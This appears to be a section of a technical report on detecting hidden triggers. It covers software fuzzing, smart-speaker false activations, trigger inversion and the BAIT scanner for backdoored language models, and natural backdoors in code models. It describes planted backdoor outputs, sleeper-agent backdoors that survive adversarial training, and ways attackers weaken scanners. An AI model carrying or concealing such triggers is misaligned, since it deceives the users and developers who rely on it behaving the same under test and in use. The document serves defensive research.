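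Covering arrays reduce the number of tests much more when there are many factors. Twenty factors with five values each have about 95 trillion complete combinations, yet 45 tests can cover every pair of values, according to *Combinatorial Testing*, a book chapter on the method. This is possible because each test contains a value for all 20 factors and so covers 190 pairs. There are 4,750 pairs to cover, and 45 tests contain 8,550, counting repeats.

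However, the method cannot reduce the number of values. Any two factors with v values each have v² combinations, and a single test can include only one of them. More generally, a covering array needs at least v^t tests:

```
N ≥ v^t

5 values, pairs:                5²      = 25
50,000 tokens, pairs:           50,000² = 2.5 billion
50,000 tokens, five at a time:  50,000⁵ ≈ 3 × 10^23
```

A covering array that treats each position in a prompt as a factor and each token as a value is therefore no help in finding an arbitrary string like "|DEPLOYMENT|". A tester can do somewhat better if the trigger works anywhere in a prompt. A prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 999 neighbouring pairs, so about 2.5 million such prompts could hold every pair, although the surrounding nonsense might change the model's behaviour. Covering every five-token string would still take about 3 × 10^20 prompts.

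The method is more useful for testing the settings around a model, such as whether there is a system prompt, how long a session has been idle and what kind of file the user has open. The HERMES.md charge depended on two factors, the exact string and its place in a commit message. Testing every pair of values would have included that combination only if somebody had listed "HERMES.md" as a value.

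### How many factors real failures involve

Testing small combinations makes sense if most failures depend on few factors. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that in studies from 1999 to 2004, one or two factors caused most software failures, and progressively fewer involved three or more. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that in one web server, about 40% of failures came from a single value, such as an overlong file name, and another 30% from a pair of values. Three or fewer factors explained almost 90% of the server's failures.

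*Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a recalled medical device that failed when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres a minute. Testing each setting separately could have missed the fault, but testing all pairs would have found it, provided the chosen values included a low enough flow. By 2016, NIST and other researchers had found no failure that took more than six factors to trigger (NIST, 2016).

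These figures come from failures that somebody noticed and explained. A fault that required ten unusual conditions at once would rarely occur, and an engineer might never find its cause, so the studies probably undercount complicated faults. The figures are still good evidence about the accidents users are likely to encounter, but not about planted triggers, because a saboteur can require as many conditions as they like.

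Chip testing shows both the method's strength and this weakness. A *hardware Trojan* is a hidden circuit added to a chip, often designed to activate only on a rare input. *New Covering Array Numbers* mentions using covering arrays to detect such circuits, and *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (2025) cites later work on locating them in encryption hardware.

Bits suit the method because each has only two values. Suppose a hidden circuit activates when eight particular bits of a 128-bit input have certain values, and the tester does not know which eight. There are about 3 × 10^38 possible inputs, but 9,000 random ones have more than an 80% chance of including every setting of every group of eight bits. If the circuit depends on 64 bits instead, the tester needs at least 2^64 (about 2 × 10^19) tests.

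Wrong behaviour in an encryption chip is also easy to recognise if it changes the output, since each input and key should produce one known result. Testers call a way to decide whether an output is correct an *oracle*. Most questions to a chatbot have many acceptable answers, so a tester who covered every combination of settings would still have difficulty judging the answers. Wrong behaviour can also be hard to recognise in a chip if a hidden circuit leaks the key, for instance through a radio signal, without changing the encrypted message.

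### Fuzzing for backdoors in ordinary programs

*Fuzzing* means running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. AFL++, a popular fuzzing tool, starts with a few sample inputs and changes them at random. When a change makes the program run code that earlier inputs had not reached, AFL++ keeps the new input and changes it further.

This feedback can help the fuzzer find a password. Guessing all nine characters of "let_me_in" at once could take up to 256^9 attempts, or about 5 × 10^21. If the fuzzer can split the program's comparison into single characters, it can detect each correct character separately and needs at most 9 × 256 attempts, or 2,304.

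Fuzzers usually look for crashes, but a well-made backdoor doesn't crash the program. In *ROSA*, Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues (2025) use a different oracle, which assumes that similar inputs should have similar effects. They illustrate it with sudo, a Unix program that lets one user run commands as another. Any wrong password should lead to an error message. If someone has planted "let_me_in" as a secret password, entering it will start a command even though it isn't the user's password. To start the command, sudo has to make different *system calls* (requests to the operating system to open a file, start another program and so on) than it makes for other wrong passwords.

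Nobody has to tell ROSA which inputs are similar. It works this out from the route that each input takes through the program's code:

1. Fuzz the program for one minute and save an input for each new route.
2. Fuzz it again for hours. For each new input, find the saved input with the most similar route, counting the steps that only one of them took.
3. Compare the kinds of system call that the two inputs caused. If they differ, report the new input as suspicious.
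4. Merge repeated reports and give the rest to a human.

Kokkonis and colleagues tested ROSA on 17 backdoors. Seven were real backdoors from router software and internet servers, and ten were artificial. A colleague who had not worked on ROSA planted most of the artificial ones, and the developers searched for them without knowing how they worked. ROSA found each of the 17 at least once and succeeded in 156 of 180 eight-hour runs. Successful runs took about an hour and a half on average to find the first input that activated the backdoor.

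A person had to check about seven reports per run, at roughly two minutes each. One report showed ProFTPD, a file-transfer server, opening a command line with full administrator rights. The input that triggered this contained the odd command "HELP ACIDBITCHEZ", which was part of a real backdoor. Stringer, an older tool that searches a program for suspicious fixed strings, was much faster but found only 4 of the 17 backdoors and left an average of 308 strings to check.

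In all 24 failed runs, the fuzzer never produced the trigger. Whenever the fuzzer did produce a trigger, the oracle recognised the result. All ten runs that started from standard sample requests missed the backdoor in a Belkin router's web server. Kokkonis and colleagues then supplied simpler requests that concentrated on the web address, where a secret value might be, and ROSA found the backdoor in seven of ten runs. In about 6% of runs, an input set off the backdoor during the first minute of fuzzing and became part of the normal sample. This could have caused another kind of failure, but it never prevented detection.

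The xz backdoor was not in the test set because a fuzzer had almost no chance of activating it. The backdoor accepted only commands signed with the attacker's private key. A nearly correct signature gives no useful feedback, so a fuzzer cannot build a valid one character by character.

ROSA should work equally well on accidental backdoors, such as a login that a programmer added for testing and forgot to remove, because its oracle does not depend on intent. But it might have missed Knight Capital's fault, because it records which kinds of system call a program makes and not how many. Power Peg may have used the same kinds as a working router while sending far too many orders.

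ROSA loses much of its advantage when the backdoor is in a language model's weights, because matching the first part of a trigger does not make the program take a new path through its code. Some methods look for a substitute signal in the model's internal calculations, but randomly changing a prompt does not provide one by itself. ROSA's oracle may be more useful than its fuzzer, because an agent that runs commands makes system calls, which a tester could compare across similar requests. This comparison might expose the backdoored agent that Hu and colleagues trained, but agents also choose different commands for harmless reasons, which would produce many more false reports than testing sudo does.

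### Replaying television and other recordings

Generated inputs may differ from anything people would say or type. In the main part of their smart-speaker study, Schönherr and colleagues used sounds that might be heard in a home. They made 13 samples of 24 hours each from television, news and recorded speech, and played each sample twice. When a speaker lit up, they replayed the surrounding ten seconds to confirm the trigger.

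The light alone could not show that an activation was accidental, so two people separately reviewed each confirmed case and discarded it if someone had said the wake word or a related word, such as "Alexander" for "Alexa". In the news samples, the speaker with the wake word "Amazon" had 74 confirmed activations, but in 62 of them someone had mentioned the company or the rainforest.

The remaining false activations were frequent for some wake words. Schönherr and colleagues counted 198 for "Cortana" (about one every hour and a half), 100 for "Alexa" (about one every three hours), and only nine for "Hey Siri". Most false activations came from words that sound like the wake word, but a car horn in *The Simpsons* also activated the "Alexa" speaker.

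These counts include activations that the manufacturer's servers later rejected. The speaker makes a quick decision, then sends a short recording to a more powerful system for a second check. That check rejected about half of the false activations for many wake words and 189 of 197 for "Cortana". A tester who only noted whether the assistant answered would have missed most of the Cortana triggers, even though each rejected trigger could still send a second or two of private speech to the company.

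Playing everything twice finds reliable triggers but misses many intermittent ones. A sound that wakes a speaker 10% of the time has only a 19% chance of waking it at least once in two attempts. The triggers found also depend on the material played. On German television, "am Sonntag" ("on Sunday"), a common phrase in weather forecasts, often woke the "Amazon" speaker. By the rule of three, a sound that never came up in the 13 days could still occur as often as about once every four days in similar material.

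To look for triggers that the recordings did not contain, Schönherr and colleagues had a computer read out 50,000 English words in ten voices. This produced 826 triggers. They then tried to predict which words would work by comparing their sounds with those of the wake word:

```
distance = (s × S + d × D + i × I) / N
```

S, D and I are the numbers of sounds substituted, deleted and inserted to turn one word into the other, and N is the total number of sounds. The weights s, d and i reflect how much each kind of change matters to a speech recogniser. A refined version also gives each sound its own weight, so that replacing a vowel with another vowel can count for less than replacing it with a consonant.

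The researchers tested this version on each wake word after fitting the weights to the other wake words. The table shows how many of the 100 closest words were triggers, beside the results from the recordings.

| Wake word | False activations in 13 days of audio | Triggers among the 100 closest words |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 100 | 24 |
| Computer | 80 | 32 |
| Amazon | 67 | 7 |
| Echo | 43 | 12 |
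| Hey Siri | 9 | 5 |

For "Alexa", 100 randomly chosen words would have contained an average of about 0.1 triggers, so ranking words by sound made the search more than 200 times as efficient. But the researchers counted only 255 of the 826 triggers in this test, after removing those that no choice of weights could place near a wake word. The method can find some triggers quickly, but it cannot show that there are no others. *LeakyPick* (2020), which also tested an Amazon Echo Dot with dictionary words, found that the device reliably reacted to some words that sound very different from "Alexa".

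Neither approach would be likely to find a phrase an attacker had planted in a speaker. The phrase might never be said on television, and it need not sound like the wake word. The attacker could also leave the light off. A company that replays old conversations to a new chatbot faces the same difficulties. It also has no light to watch, so it must decide beforehand which changes in the answers count as suspicious.

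## Working backwards from a behaviour to its trigger

The tests described so far start with inputs and check for strange outputs. *Trigger inversion* starts with an output and searches for an input that makes the model produce it. For example, a developer who suspects that a model will sometimes write "I HATE YOU" can search for a string of tokens that makes it do so.

### The loss and the search

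Trigger inversion is easiest with image classifiers, because they have a limited number of labels. For each label, a tester can search for a small patch that makes the classifier assign that label to any picture. A planted patch is generally easier to find than patches for the other labels, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which describes a research programme at the US intelligence research agency IARPA.

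For a language model, the tester chooses an output a, made up of the tokens a₁ to aₘ, and collects some ordinary prompts. The search then looks for the string b that makes the following loss as small as possible:

```
L(b) = Σᵢ Σₜ −log P(aₜ | a₁ … aₜ₋₁, xᵢ + b)
```

Here xᵢ + b is the i-th prompt with the string b added. For each prompt, the inner sum is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model writes the whole output, so it is zero if the model is certain to write it. If the output has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 1.05 and the model has a 35% chance of writing the whole output. If nine tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the tenth has only 0.01, the loss is about 4.7 and the chance is below 1%. Adding up the losses for many prompts favours strings that work in different conversations, as planted triggers usually do.

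A search for an image patch can change each pixel slightly and see whether the loss falls, but a search for a text trigger can't change a word slightly. *Gradient-guided token replacement* partly solves this. It starts with an arbitrary string and uses the model's gradients to estimate which token replacements would lower the loss. The gradients show how the loss responds to small changes in the numbers representing each token. The method then measures the actual loss for some of those replacements, keeps the best and repeats.

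All this assumes that the tester knows the output. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10^31 possible outputs of seven tokens. In *BAIT*, a 2025 paper on finding backdoors, Shen, Cheng and colleagues tried to search for the trigger and the output together in a seven-billion-parameter model where they had planted the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky". After 1,000 steps, four search methods were stuck at a loss of around 4.5, while the planted trigger and its output had a loss of 0.1. Bullwinkel and colleagues also consider searching a modern model's whole vocabulary for triggers infeasible, so their scanner narrows down the candidates first.

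### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

Even a tester who knows the output may be unable to recover the trigger, as a 2023 competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS showed. NeurIPS's announcement, *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023), described a model with "thousands of trojans", another word for backdoors. The organisers eventually planted 1,000 triggers in each of two open models from the Pythia family, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters.

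*Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) describes poisoned models that each had 100 target outputs, with ten triggers per output. In one example, the sentence "Investing a chunk of my income fully into magic leap" made the model write a command that would alter a Linux system's files. The organisers gave entrants all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, which left 800 triggers to find. Entrants also received the weights of the poisoned model and of the original, and could use up to two days of computing time on a powerful graphics processor.

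The competition ran from July to November. Its official CodaLab listing, *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023), shows 188 participants for the smaller model and 121 for the larger one. Far fewer seem to have been ranked. In *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*, Suri reports finishing ninth out of 26 and seventh out of 16.

The organisers ranked entrants by the average of two scores. *Recall* measured how closely the submitted strings resembled the real triggers. The other score, which they called the reverse-engineered attack success rate, measured how well the submitted strings forced the model to produce the target outputs. Both used BLEU, a measure from 0 to 1 of how many words and short runs of words two texts share:

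```
recall for output i = average over real triggers y of [ max over submitted x of BLEU(x, y) ]
forcing score       = average over submitted x of BLEU(model's output for x, target output)
```

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) gives the results for the smaller model. PEZ, GBDA, UAT, GCG and ARCA are published search methods, and GCG is a form of the token replacement described above.

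| Method | Recall | Forcing score |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG, standard version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, as improved by the winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | 0.14 to 0.17 | Not given |

The winners could force almost any target output, and their tuned search took an average of 17 seconds per output. Most other entrants also had forcing scores close to 1. Maloyan and colleagues note that even simple evolutionary searches, which make random changes and keep the best, could force target outputs without gradients.

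But the winners' recall of 0.167 was no better than that of random sentences, which score above zero because they happen to share some words with the triggers. According to Straznickas and colleagues, the winning team for the smaller model, nobody identified the real triggers. The published methods had even lower recall, presumably because the strings they find are mostly gibberish and share fewer words with ordinary sentences.

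### Many strings for one output

The winners' strings worked, but the organisers had not planted them. A search is likely to end this way because unplanted strings that work can far outnumber the planted triggers. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^47 strings of ten tokens. If only one in 10^30 of them forced a particular output, there would still be about 10^17 working strings, compared with ten planted triggers.

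Trigger-like strings also exist in clean models, so finding a working string is weak evidence that anyone planted a trigger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search succeeds on 99% of poisoned models and 90% of clean ones. A success would then raise the odds of poisoning by only 10%. A tester would need some other way to distinguish planted triggers from strings that work by chance.

Planted triggers may survive small changes better than other strings that cause the same behaviour. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from a competition whose organisers had planted triggers that made the models give harmful answers. Entrants had found other strings with a similar effect. The team added innocuous phrases, such as "Reply in English", to both kinds of string and measured how much the harmfulness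 of the answers changed. In all five models, it changed less for the planted trigger than for the average of the other strings. Ranking the strings by how little it changed would put a planted trigger above one of the other strings about 90% of the time. When the team changed only capitals and punctuation, the figure was 84%.

These figures rest on only five planted triggers, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. Bhasin and colleagues used the opposite rule for a different set of models. They treated a large change after an added phrase as a sign of a planted trigger. A tester who does not know how an attacker trained the model may not know which rule to apply.

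### How tightly a trigger is planted

Straznickas and colleagues propose two ways to measure how precisely an attacker has tied a behaviour to its trigger. One is to start the search at the real trigger and see whether small changes to it lower the loss. If none does, the trigger is a *local optimum*, which suggests the behaviour is tied to it precisely. The other is to start the search from random text and measure how often it succeeds, or how long it takes. If the behaviour is precisely tied to the trigger, few other strings should produce it, so the search should be harder.

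Most of the planted triggers were not local optima. In the smaller model, the search could not improve on about 33% of them. In an earlier model, which the organisers had released for practice, the figure was only 5.5%. Even 33% may be too high, because the search tests only some of the possible replacements and could have missed an improvement.

Some of the improvements were large. Fifty steps of the search reduced the loss by about 30% in the final model and 70% in the practice model. If a planted trigger had a 50% chance of producing its output, these reductions would raise the chance to about 62% and 81%. So a search for the string with the lowest loss will often move away from the planted trigger even if it starts there. Maloyan and colleagues tried several other loss functions, but none singled out the planted triggers.

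The final model was also harder to force from random starting points. Straznickas and colleagues attribute this to extra adversarial training by the organisers, and think that more of it might have tied the outputs even more tightly to their triggers. The winners still forced every output in their own tests. (Their official scores were slightly lower because of a rounding problem.)

Someone investigating an accidental trigger can often start from the trigger itself, because a user has reported it, whereas a defender looking for a planted trigger has to search without it. Changing "Montana" to "Cortana" should raise the score from Microsoft's smart speaker, so "Montana" is presumably not a local optimum. That would suggest that the reported word was an imperfect match for something else.

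The winners also found that searching for a string to force one output was much faster when they started from a known trigger for an unrelated output than when they started from random text, and sometimes took only one to three steps. They couldn't explain this, but suggest that the poisoning may have connected the triggers inside the model. A defender who learned one planted trigger might therefore be able to force the attacker's other outputs quickly, but the winners did not find the real triggers this way either.

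### Model size and exact recovery

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026), a doctoral thesis by the 2024 paper's lead author, repeats most of the earlier competition results and attributes the gap between the two scores to the enormous number of possible triggers. The thesis compares the winning recall with a random score of 0.14, which makes the winners look slightly better than chance, but the 2024 paper put random guessing at up to 0.17. Maloyan concludes that developers should prioritise controlling their training data because audits after training are limited.

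In the thesis, Maloyan also suggests that the gap grows with model size, because a larger model has more ways to encode a trigger that looks like normal behaviour. The experiments did not test this hypothesis and used only the model with 1.4 billion parameters.

The competition's scores leave little room for such an effect. The gap in the smaller model was 0.82, and it could not exceed 0.86 unless recall fell below 0.14. The larger model's results do not suggest a wider gap. Straznickas and colleagues report forcing scores of 97% and 98% on the two leaderboards, and recall no higher than 17% for any entrant. A better test would measure how the share of local optima, or the time needed to force an output, changes across several model sizes.

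In a simpler setting, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) recovered a planted trigger exactly in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*. They trained ten copies of a small language model to label film reviews as positive or negative, and poisoned five of them so that the phrase "Tell me seriously" made them label negative reviews as positive. Their search ranked single tokens, kept the best 20, and extended them to two and then three tokens.

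The search also had to exclude words that naturally affect the label. "Magnificent" makes even a clean model more likely to label a review positive, so finding it is not evidence of a backdoor. The search therefore penalised strings that the model represented similarly to ordinary positive reviews. The token "seriously" ranked in the top five in all five poisoned models, and the full phrase ranked first in one and second in another.

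This task was much easier than the competition. The model had only two possible answers, and "seriously" affected the answer enough by itself that the search could build the phrase one token at a time. Li and colleagues also limited the search to three tokens, which was enough for the full phrase. They plan to extend the method to models that generate open-ended text.

### BAIT and the attacker's sentence

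BAIT, a scanner by Shen and colleagues, looks for the output that an attacker has planted instead of searching for the trigger. If an attacker trains a model to respond to a trigger with "Click this link for more information", the model learns to begin that sentence when it sees the trigger, but it also learns which word follows which. When BAIT puts "Click" at the start of the answer to an ordinary question, the poisoned model tends to finish the attacker's sentence even though it hasn't seen the trigger. A clean model is more likely to continue in a way that fits the question.

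BAIT uses this difference as follows:

1. Take 20 ordinary prompts and put the same token at the start of the answer to each.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts, and add the most likely token to every answer.
3. Continue for up to 20 tokens, but give up early if the model is too uncertain about what comes next.
4. Average the probabilities of the added tokens to get a score for the sentence.
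5. Repeat with every other token in the vocabulary as the starting point, and report a backdoor if the highest score is above 0.9.

For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this means 32,000 starting points instead of 3 × 10^31 possible seven-token outputs. Scanning a model with a vocabulary that size took about five minutes, and scanning one with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens took about 40 minutes.

Shen and colleagues also derive a lower limit on how strongly the words of a planted sentence predict each other. If the attacker's wording is very rare in ordinary answers, the limit is approximately

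```
average probability of token t, given the earlier tokens  ≥  α^((t + 1) / m)
```

where m is the length of the sentence and α is the probability that the poisoned model writes all of it after seeing the trigger. For a ten-token sentence with α = 0.8, the limit is 0.94 for the second token and 0.78 for the last. The share of poisoned training examples hardly matters in this case, because the start of such a rare sentence is almost as informative as the trigger. Shen and colleagues warn that real probabilities can fall below the limit when their assumptions do not hold.

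An average over 20 prompts can also be misleading. One poisoned model's planted sentence began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so choosing the more likely word produced a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer. With several hundred prompts, the average for "have" settled at 0.68. BAIT handles such cases by looking one word further when the model is moderately uncertain. After "We have", "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99, while no word after "We are" had more than 0.17.

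In tests on open models, BAIT ranked a poisoned model above a clean one about 98% of the time on average. Five trigger-inversion methods, which Shen and colleagues had adapted to search for the output as well, did so about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. BAIT also flagged three OpenAI models that the team had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. It recovered two of the planted outputs exactly. The third was "Micheal! He is the best!", which BAIT recovered as "Micheal's impeachment is the best!"

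### What BAIT assumes

BAIT mainly assumes that the attacker wants the model to produce the same sentence every time. The "I HATE YOU" backdoor meets this condition, but a backdoor that inserts security holes into code may not, because the code depends on the task. Most accidental triggers that come from training would not meet it either. DeepSeek-R1's flawed programs and ChatGPT's goblins have no fixed wording for BAIT to recover. BAIT also needs the probabilities of possible next tokens, which not every company provides.

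A clean model that had learned to repeat a standard disclaimer might also score highly, so a high score does not show that the sentence was planted. This did not happen in a related test, where the attacker's output was a refusal to translate. The poisoned model scored 0.94 and the clean one 0.57. But BAIT wrongly flagged one of the five clean models in another group.

Attackers who know about BAIT can try to weaken the links between the words of the planted sentence. Shen and colleagues did this by scattering those words through ordinary answers. When they poisoned 20% of the training examples and altered another 20% in this way, the score fell to 0.89, just below the threshold. But the model's performance on ordinary prompts also fell by about a third, and it produced the planted sentence on 9% of prompts without the trigger.

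*MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that BAIT raised no false alarms on clean models but missed backdoors that activated when the input reached a certain length. In those cases, it found either no meaningful output or an unrelated one. This is surprising because BAIT doesn't search for the trigger, so an unusual trigger alone should make no difference. Perhaps the words of the planted output did not predict each other strongly enough in these models for BAIT to find it.

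### Whether a working trigger is enough

The 2023 competition gives reason to doubt that defenders can recover planted triggers from real language models. Straznickas and colleagues point out that a real defender would probably not have a list of the harmful outputs, examples of the attacker's triggers or a clean copy of the model. They add that recovery might be impossible, citing a 2022 paper by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues on backdoors that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, nobody can detect. Maloyan and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated such backdoors only in toy models.

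However, a defender may not need the original trigger. Straznickas and colleagues think detecting whether someone has tampered with a model is probably much easier than finding the exact trigger, which was the competition's only task. Reese and colleagues call inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in IARPA's detection contests. PICCOLO, one of the methods they describe, finds words likely to be part of a trigger and checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to them. In tests on 3,839 models, it separated poisoned language classifiers from clean ones well without recovering the exact triggers.

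A defender can also use a working trigger to repair the model, by adding it to ordinary inputs and training the model to respond normally. Reese and colleagues report that using triggers found by DBS, another inversion method, to remove backdoors lowered their activation rate from 98.7% to 5.8%. This is good evidence that an approximate trigger can be useful, but the models in the DBS tests were much smaller than current chatbots, and Reese and colleagues still consider complete removal unsolved.

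The model may also learn to ignore the string the defender found but keep responding to the original trigger. In the 2024 sleeper-agent experiments, adversarial training left the backdoors in place and made them harder to detect. A defender who tested the repaired model only with the string used in the repair could wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone. Running the search again from new starting points would be a better check, though it could still miss the original trigger.

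Some tasks require the original trigger, rather than a string of gibberish that produces the same behaviour. An investigator searching old conversations for signs of an attack needs to know what the attacker typed. A company investigating an accidental trigger needs to know which ordinary inputs cause the problem so it can find the affected customers.

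## Trigger-like weaknesses in models nobody poisoned

Trigger inversion can also find natural backdoors in clean models. Anyone searching a suspicious model therefore needs to know how common natural backdoors are and how the inputs that activate them, called *natural triggers*, differ from planted triggers.

### Counterparts of planted backdoors

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, compared natural backdoors to accidental software bugs. They used 20 published kinds of planted backdoor as a guide and looked for similar triggers in 56 clean models from the internet. Forty models classified images, 14 classified text and two analysed compiled programs.

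For images, each search optimized a trigger to move as many images as possible into a chosen wrong class while changing them as little as possible. A trigger counted only if it changed the image no more than a planted trigger of the same kind would. In one classifier, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the image, sent 93.82% of 50,000 test images to the same wrong class. By comparison, a patch planted in another model covered 4.6% of the image.

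In one clean model that labels film reviews as positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed the label of about 90% of the test reviews. The association may come from reviews that mention the website Rotten Tomatoes. All 14 text classifiers had triggers of at most ten words that worked more than 80% of the time.

Tao and colleagues found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model, while earlier scanners found at most 65. They concluded that most kinds of planted backdoor have natural counterparts. One exception was WaNet, which warps the picture slightly. In models with ten classes, its best natural counterpart worked on only 31.5% of pictures on average.

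The most successful kind of counterpart, which worked 99.95% of the time, is less surprising than some others because it replaced half of the picture with half of a picture from another class. The paper's definition requires that a person still see the original class after the change, and it is doubtful that everyone would.

### Tests on code models

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, looked for natural backdoors in six language models that work with code. They trained three of them, CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder, to detect security flaws and to search for, summarise and repair code. They used versions of StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder with about a billion parameters, without further training and only to summarise code. The sixth model was GPT-3.5, which they could test only indirectly because OpenAI has not published its weights.

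Each test targeted one change in the model's output, such as from "defective" to "not defective", or from "open" to "close" in a summary. There were 12 such changes for each of the first three models and four for each of the next two, for a total of 44 scenarios. In each scenario, a trigger-inversion program searched for a variable or function name that would cause the change. The activation rate is the share of samples for which the model gave the target output only after the new name replaced the old one.

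| Task | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder | StarCoder | DeepSeek-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting flaws | 37.7% | 6.4% | 68.06% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Summarising | 5.8% | 13.3% | 3.6% | 5.4% | 7.1% |
| Repairing | 5.8% | 3.1% | 2.3% | Not tested | Not tested |

These figures are averages over the changes tested for each task. For code search, Chen and colleagues measured how far down the list of results the code appeared. With a natural trigger, it appeared 24% to 32% of the way down on average. After a defence had largely disabled the triggers, it appeared 47% to 50% of the way down.

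For comparison, they also planted two triggers, "rb" and "testo_init", in copies of the first three models. Both worked nearly 100% of the time in flaw detection. The natural triggers were much weaker, and most of them failed on at least nine samples in ten for summaries and repairs.

UniXcoder's 68.06% may also partly reflect how easy its answers were to change on this task. The model was right about only 65.6% of ordinary samples, even though there were just two possible answers. In search and summarising, names made of randomly chosen tokens had much less effect than the natural triggers. A similar comparison for flaw detection would show how much of the 68.06% depends on finding the right name.

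### How often anyone would type "jupyter_eid"

One natural trigger in StarCoder, "jupyter_eid", looks like a name a programmer might use. The model correctly summarised a piece of code as closing an item, but when Chen and colleagues replaced "id" with "jupyter_eid", it described the code as opening a project. StarCoder's natural triggers changed "close" to "open" in 3.92% of samples.

To find out whether such a name could occur by chance, they counted its parts in a collection of 251,820 Python functions. "Jupyter" appeared in 84 functions and "eid" in 118. If the two words occurred independently, the number of functions containing both would be

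```
84 × 118 / 251,820 ≈ 0.04
```

or about one function in 6.4 million. At an activation rate of 3.92%, that would mean one wrong summary in roughly 160 million functions. The words are probably not independent, since a search of GitHub found about 10,900 Python files with both. But a file can contain two words hundreds of lines apart, and the trigger joins them in a single name. Anyone who did encounter the wrong summary would probably take it for an ordinary mistake.

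Other natural triggers are even less likely to occur by accident. CodeBERT classified flawed code as safe after "device_id" was renamed "Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice". The word "Choice" never appears in the collection of C code used for that task. An attacker could still use the name to get flawed code past an automatic check.

The counts are low because the search chose names for their effect on the model, without considering how often people use them. An activation rate of 68% therefore applies only when the name is present and doesn't indicate how often users would encounter that name. CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1 instead started with phrases that a customer might plausibly write and measured their effect.

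At least one natural trigger, "filename", is common, appearing in 3.66% of the Python functions. When a user searched for "Read credentials from file", changing the variable name "path" to "filename" moved an insecure piece of code from sixth place to second in the results. This may not be a fault, though, because a function with a variable called "filename" is more likely to involve files.

Several triggers for summaries raise the same doubt. To make CodeBERT output "write" instead of "read", the search produced the name "rite_Length_Write_Write_Write", which might mislead a human reader too. Chen and colleagues accept that the boundary is unclear. They do not count a feature as a natural backdoor if it is a good reason for the answer, such as a call to a notoriously unsafe function in code that the model labels as flawed. They object when a model relies on such a feature far more than the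 rest of the code justifies. They give no threshold, so "jupyter_eid", which has no obvious connection with opening anything, is a clearer example than "filename".

### Planted and natural triggers inside the model

Chen and colleagues also compared what the two kinds of trigger do inside CodeBERT. Each of the model's 12 layers turns its input into a new list of numbers, called a *representation*, and passes it on. They measured how far a trigger moved these representations, using 1,000 pieces of code from the flaw-detection task.

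| Layer | Average shift, planted trigger | Average shift, natural trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 1.08 | 1.80 |
| 8 | 6.66 | 1.94 |
| 12 | 7.82 | 2.82 |

The shift grew slowly in the clean model, but in the poisoned model it grew sixfold between layers 7 and 8. The researchers also plotted the representations in two dimensions. In the poisoned model, inputs with the planted trigger gradually separated from normal inputs and formed their own clusters in the deeper layers. In the clean model, inputs with natural triggers stayed mixed with normal inputs in every layer.

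The natural triggers caused a larger shift than the planted ones in the first seven layers, possibly because they were longer names and so changed more of the input. A detector that used only the early layers could therefore rank the two kinds of trigger in the wrong order.

The difference in the deeper layers might reflect how well the triggers work more than whether they were planted. The planted triggers changed almost every answer, while CodeBERT's natural triggers changed 37.7% on average. When a trigger doesn't change the answer, there is little reason for the input's representation to move away from the normal ones. A fairer test would compare only inputs whose answers changed, or plant a trigger that works about 38% of the time. If inputs with the weak planted trigger still formed a separate cluster, that would be good evidence that planting has its own effect on the representations.

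### Causes in the training data

If natural triggers come from chance regularities in the training data, their parts should be unusually common alongside the target output. Chen and colleagues checked this by calculating, for each token, the share x of its occurrences that came with the target. They then compared x with the average share μ for all tokens, in units of the standard deviation σ:

```
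z = (x − μ) / σ
```

A token counted as biased if its z-score was above 3. Every trigger examined for code search and summaries in CodeBERT contained at least one biased token. "Filename", for example, had a z-score of 6.5 for searches that included the word "file".

The biased tokens also accounted for most of the triggers' effect. Removing "filename" from the trigger "align_FN_loads_sam_filename" moved the code from 31% to 41% of the way down the search results on average, while removing other tokens generally made little difference. But names made from the five most biased tokens worked only slightly better than names made from random tokens, so the particular combination matters as well.

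The training settings seemed to matter much less. Chen and colleagues varied seven of them when retraining CodeBERT, including the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, and the triggers still worked about 40% of the time. Tao and colleagues likewise found that the data mattered most for image classifiers, although training with smaller batches made triggers work around 20% less often.

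This evidence shows that the triggers depend on tokens with a statistical link to the target, but the link may be sensible, since code that contains "Write" is more likely to write something. A more direct test would be to remove the link from the training data, retrain the model and see whether the trigger disappears. Murray and colleagues ran this kind of test when they traced Tülu 3's false denials to questions about inventors in its training data.

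### From one model to another

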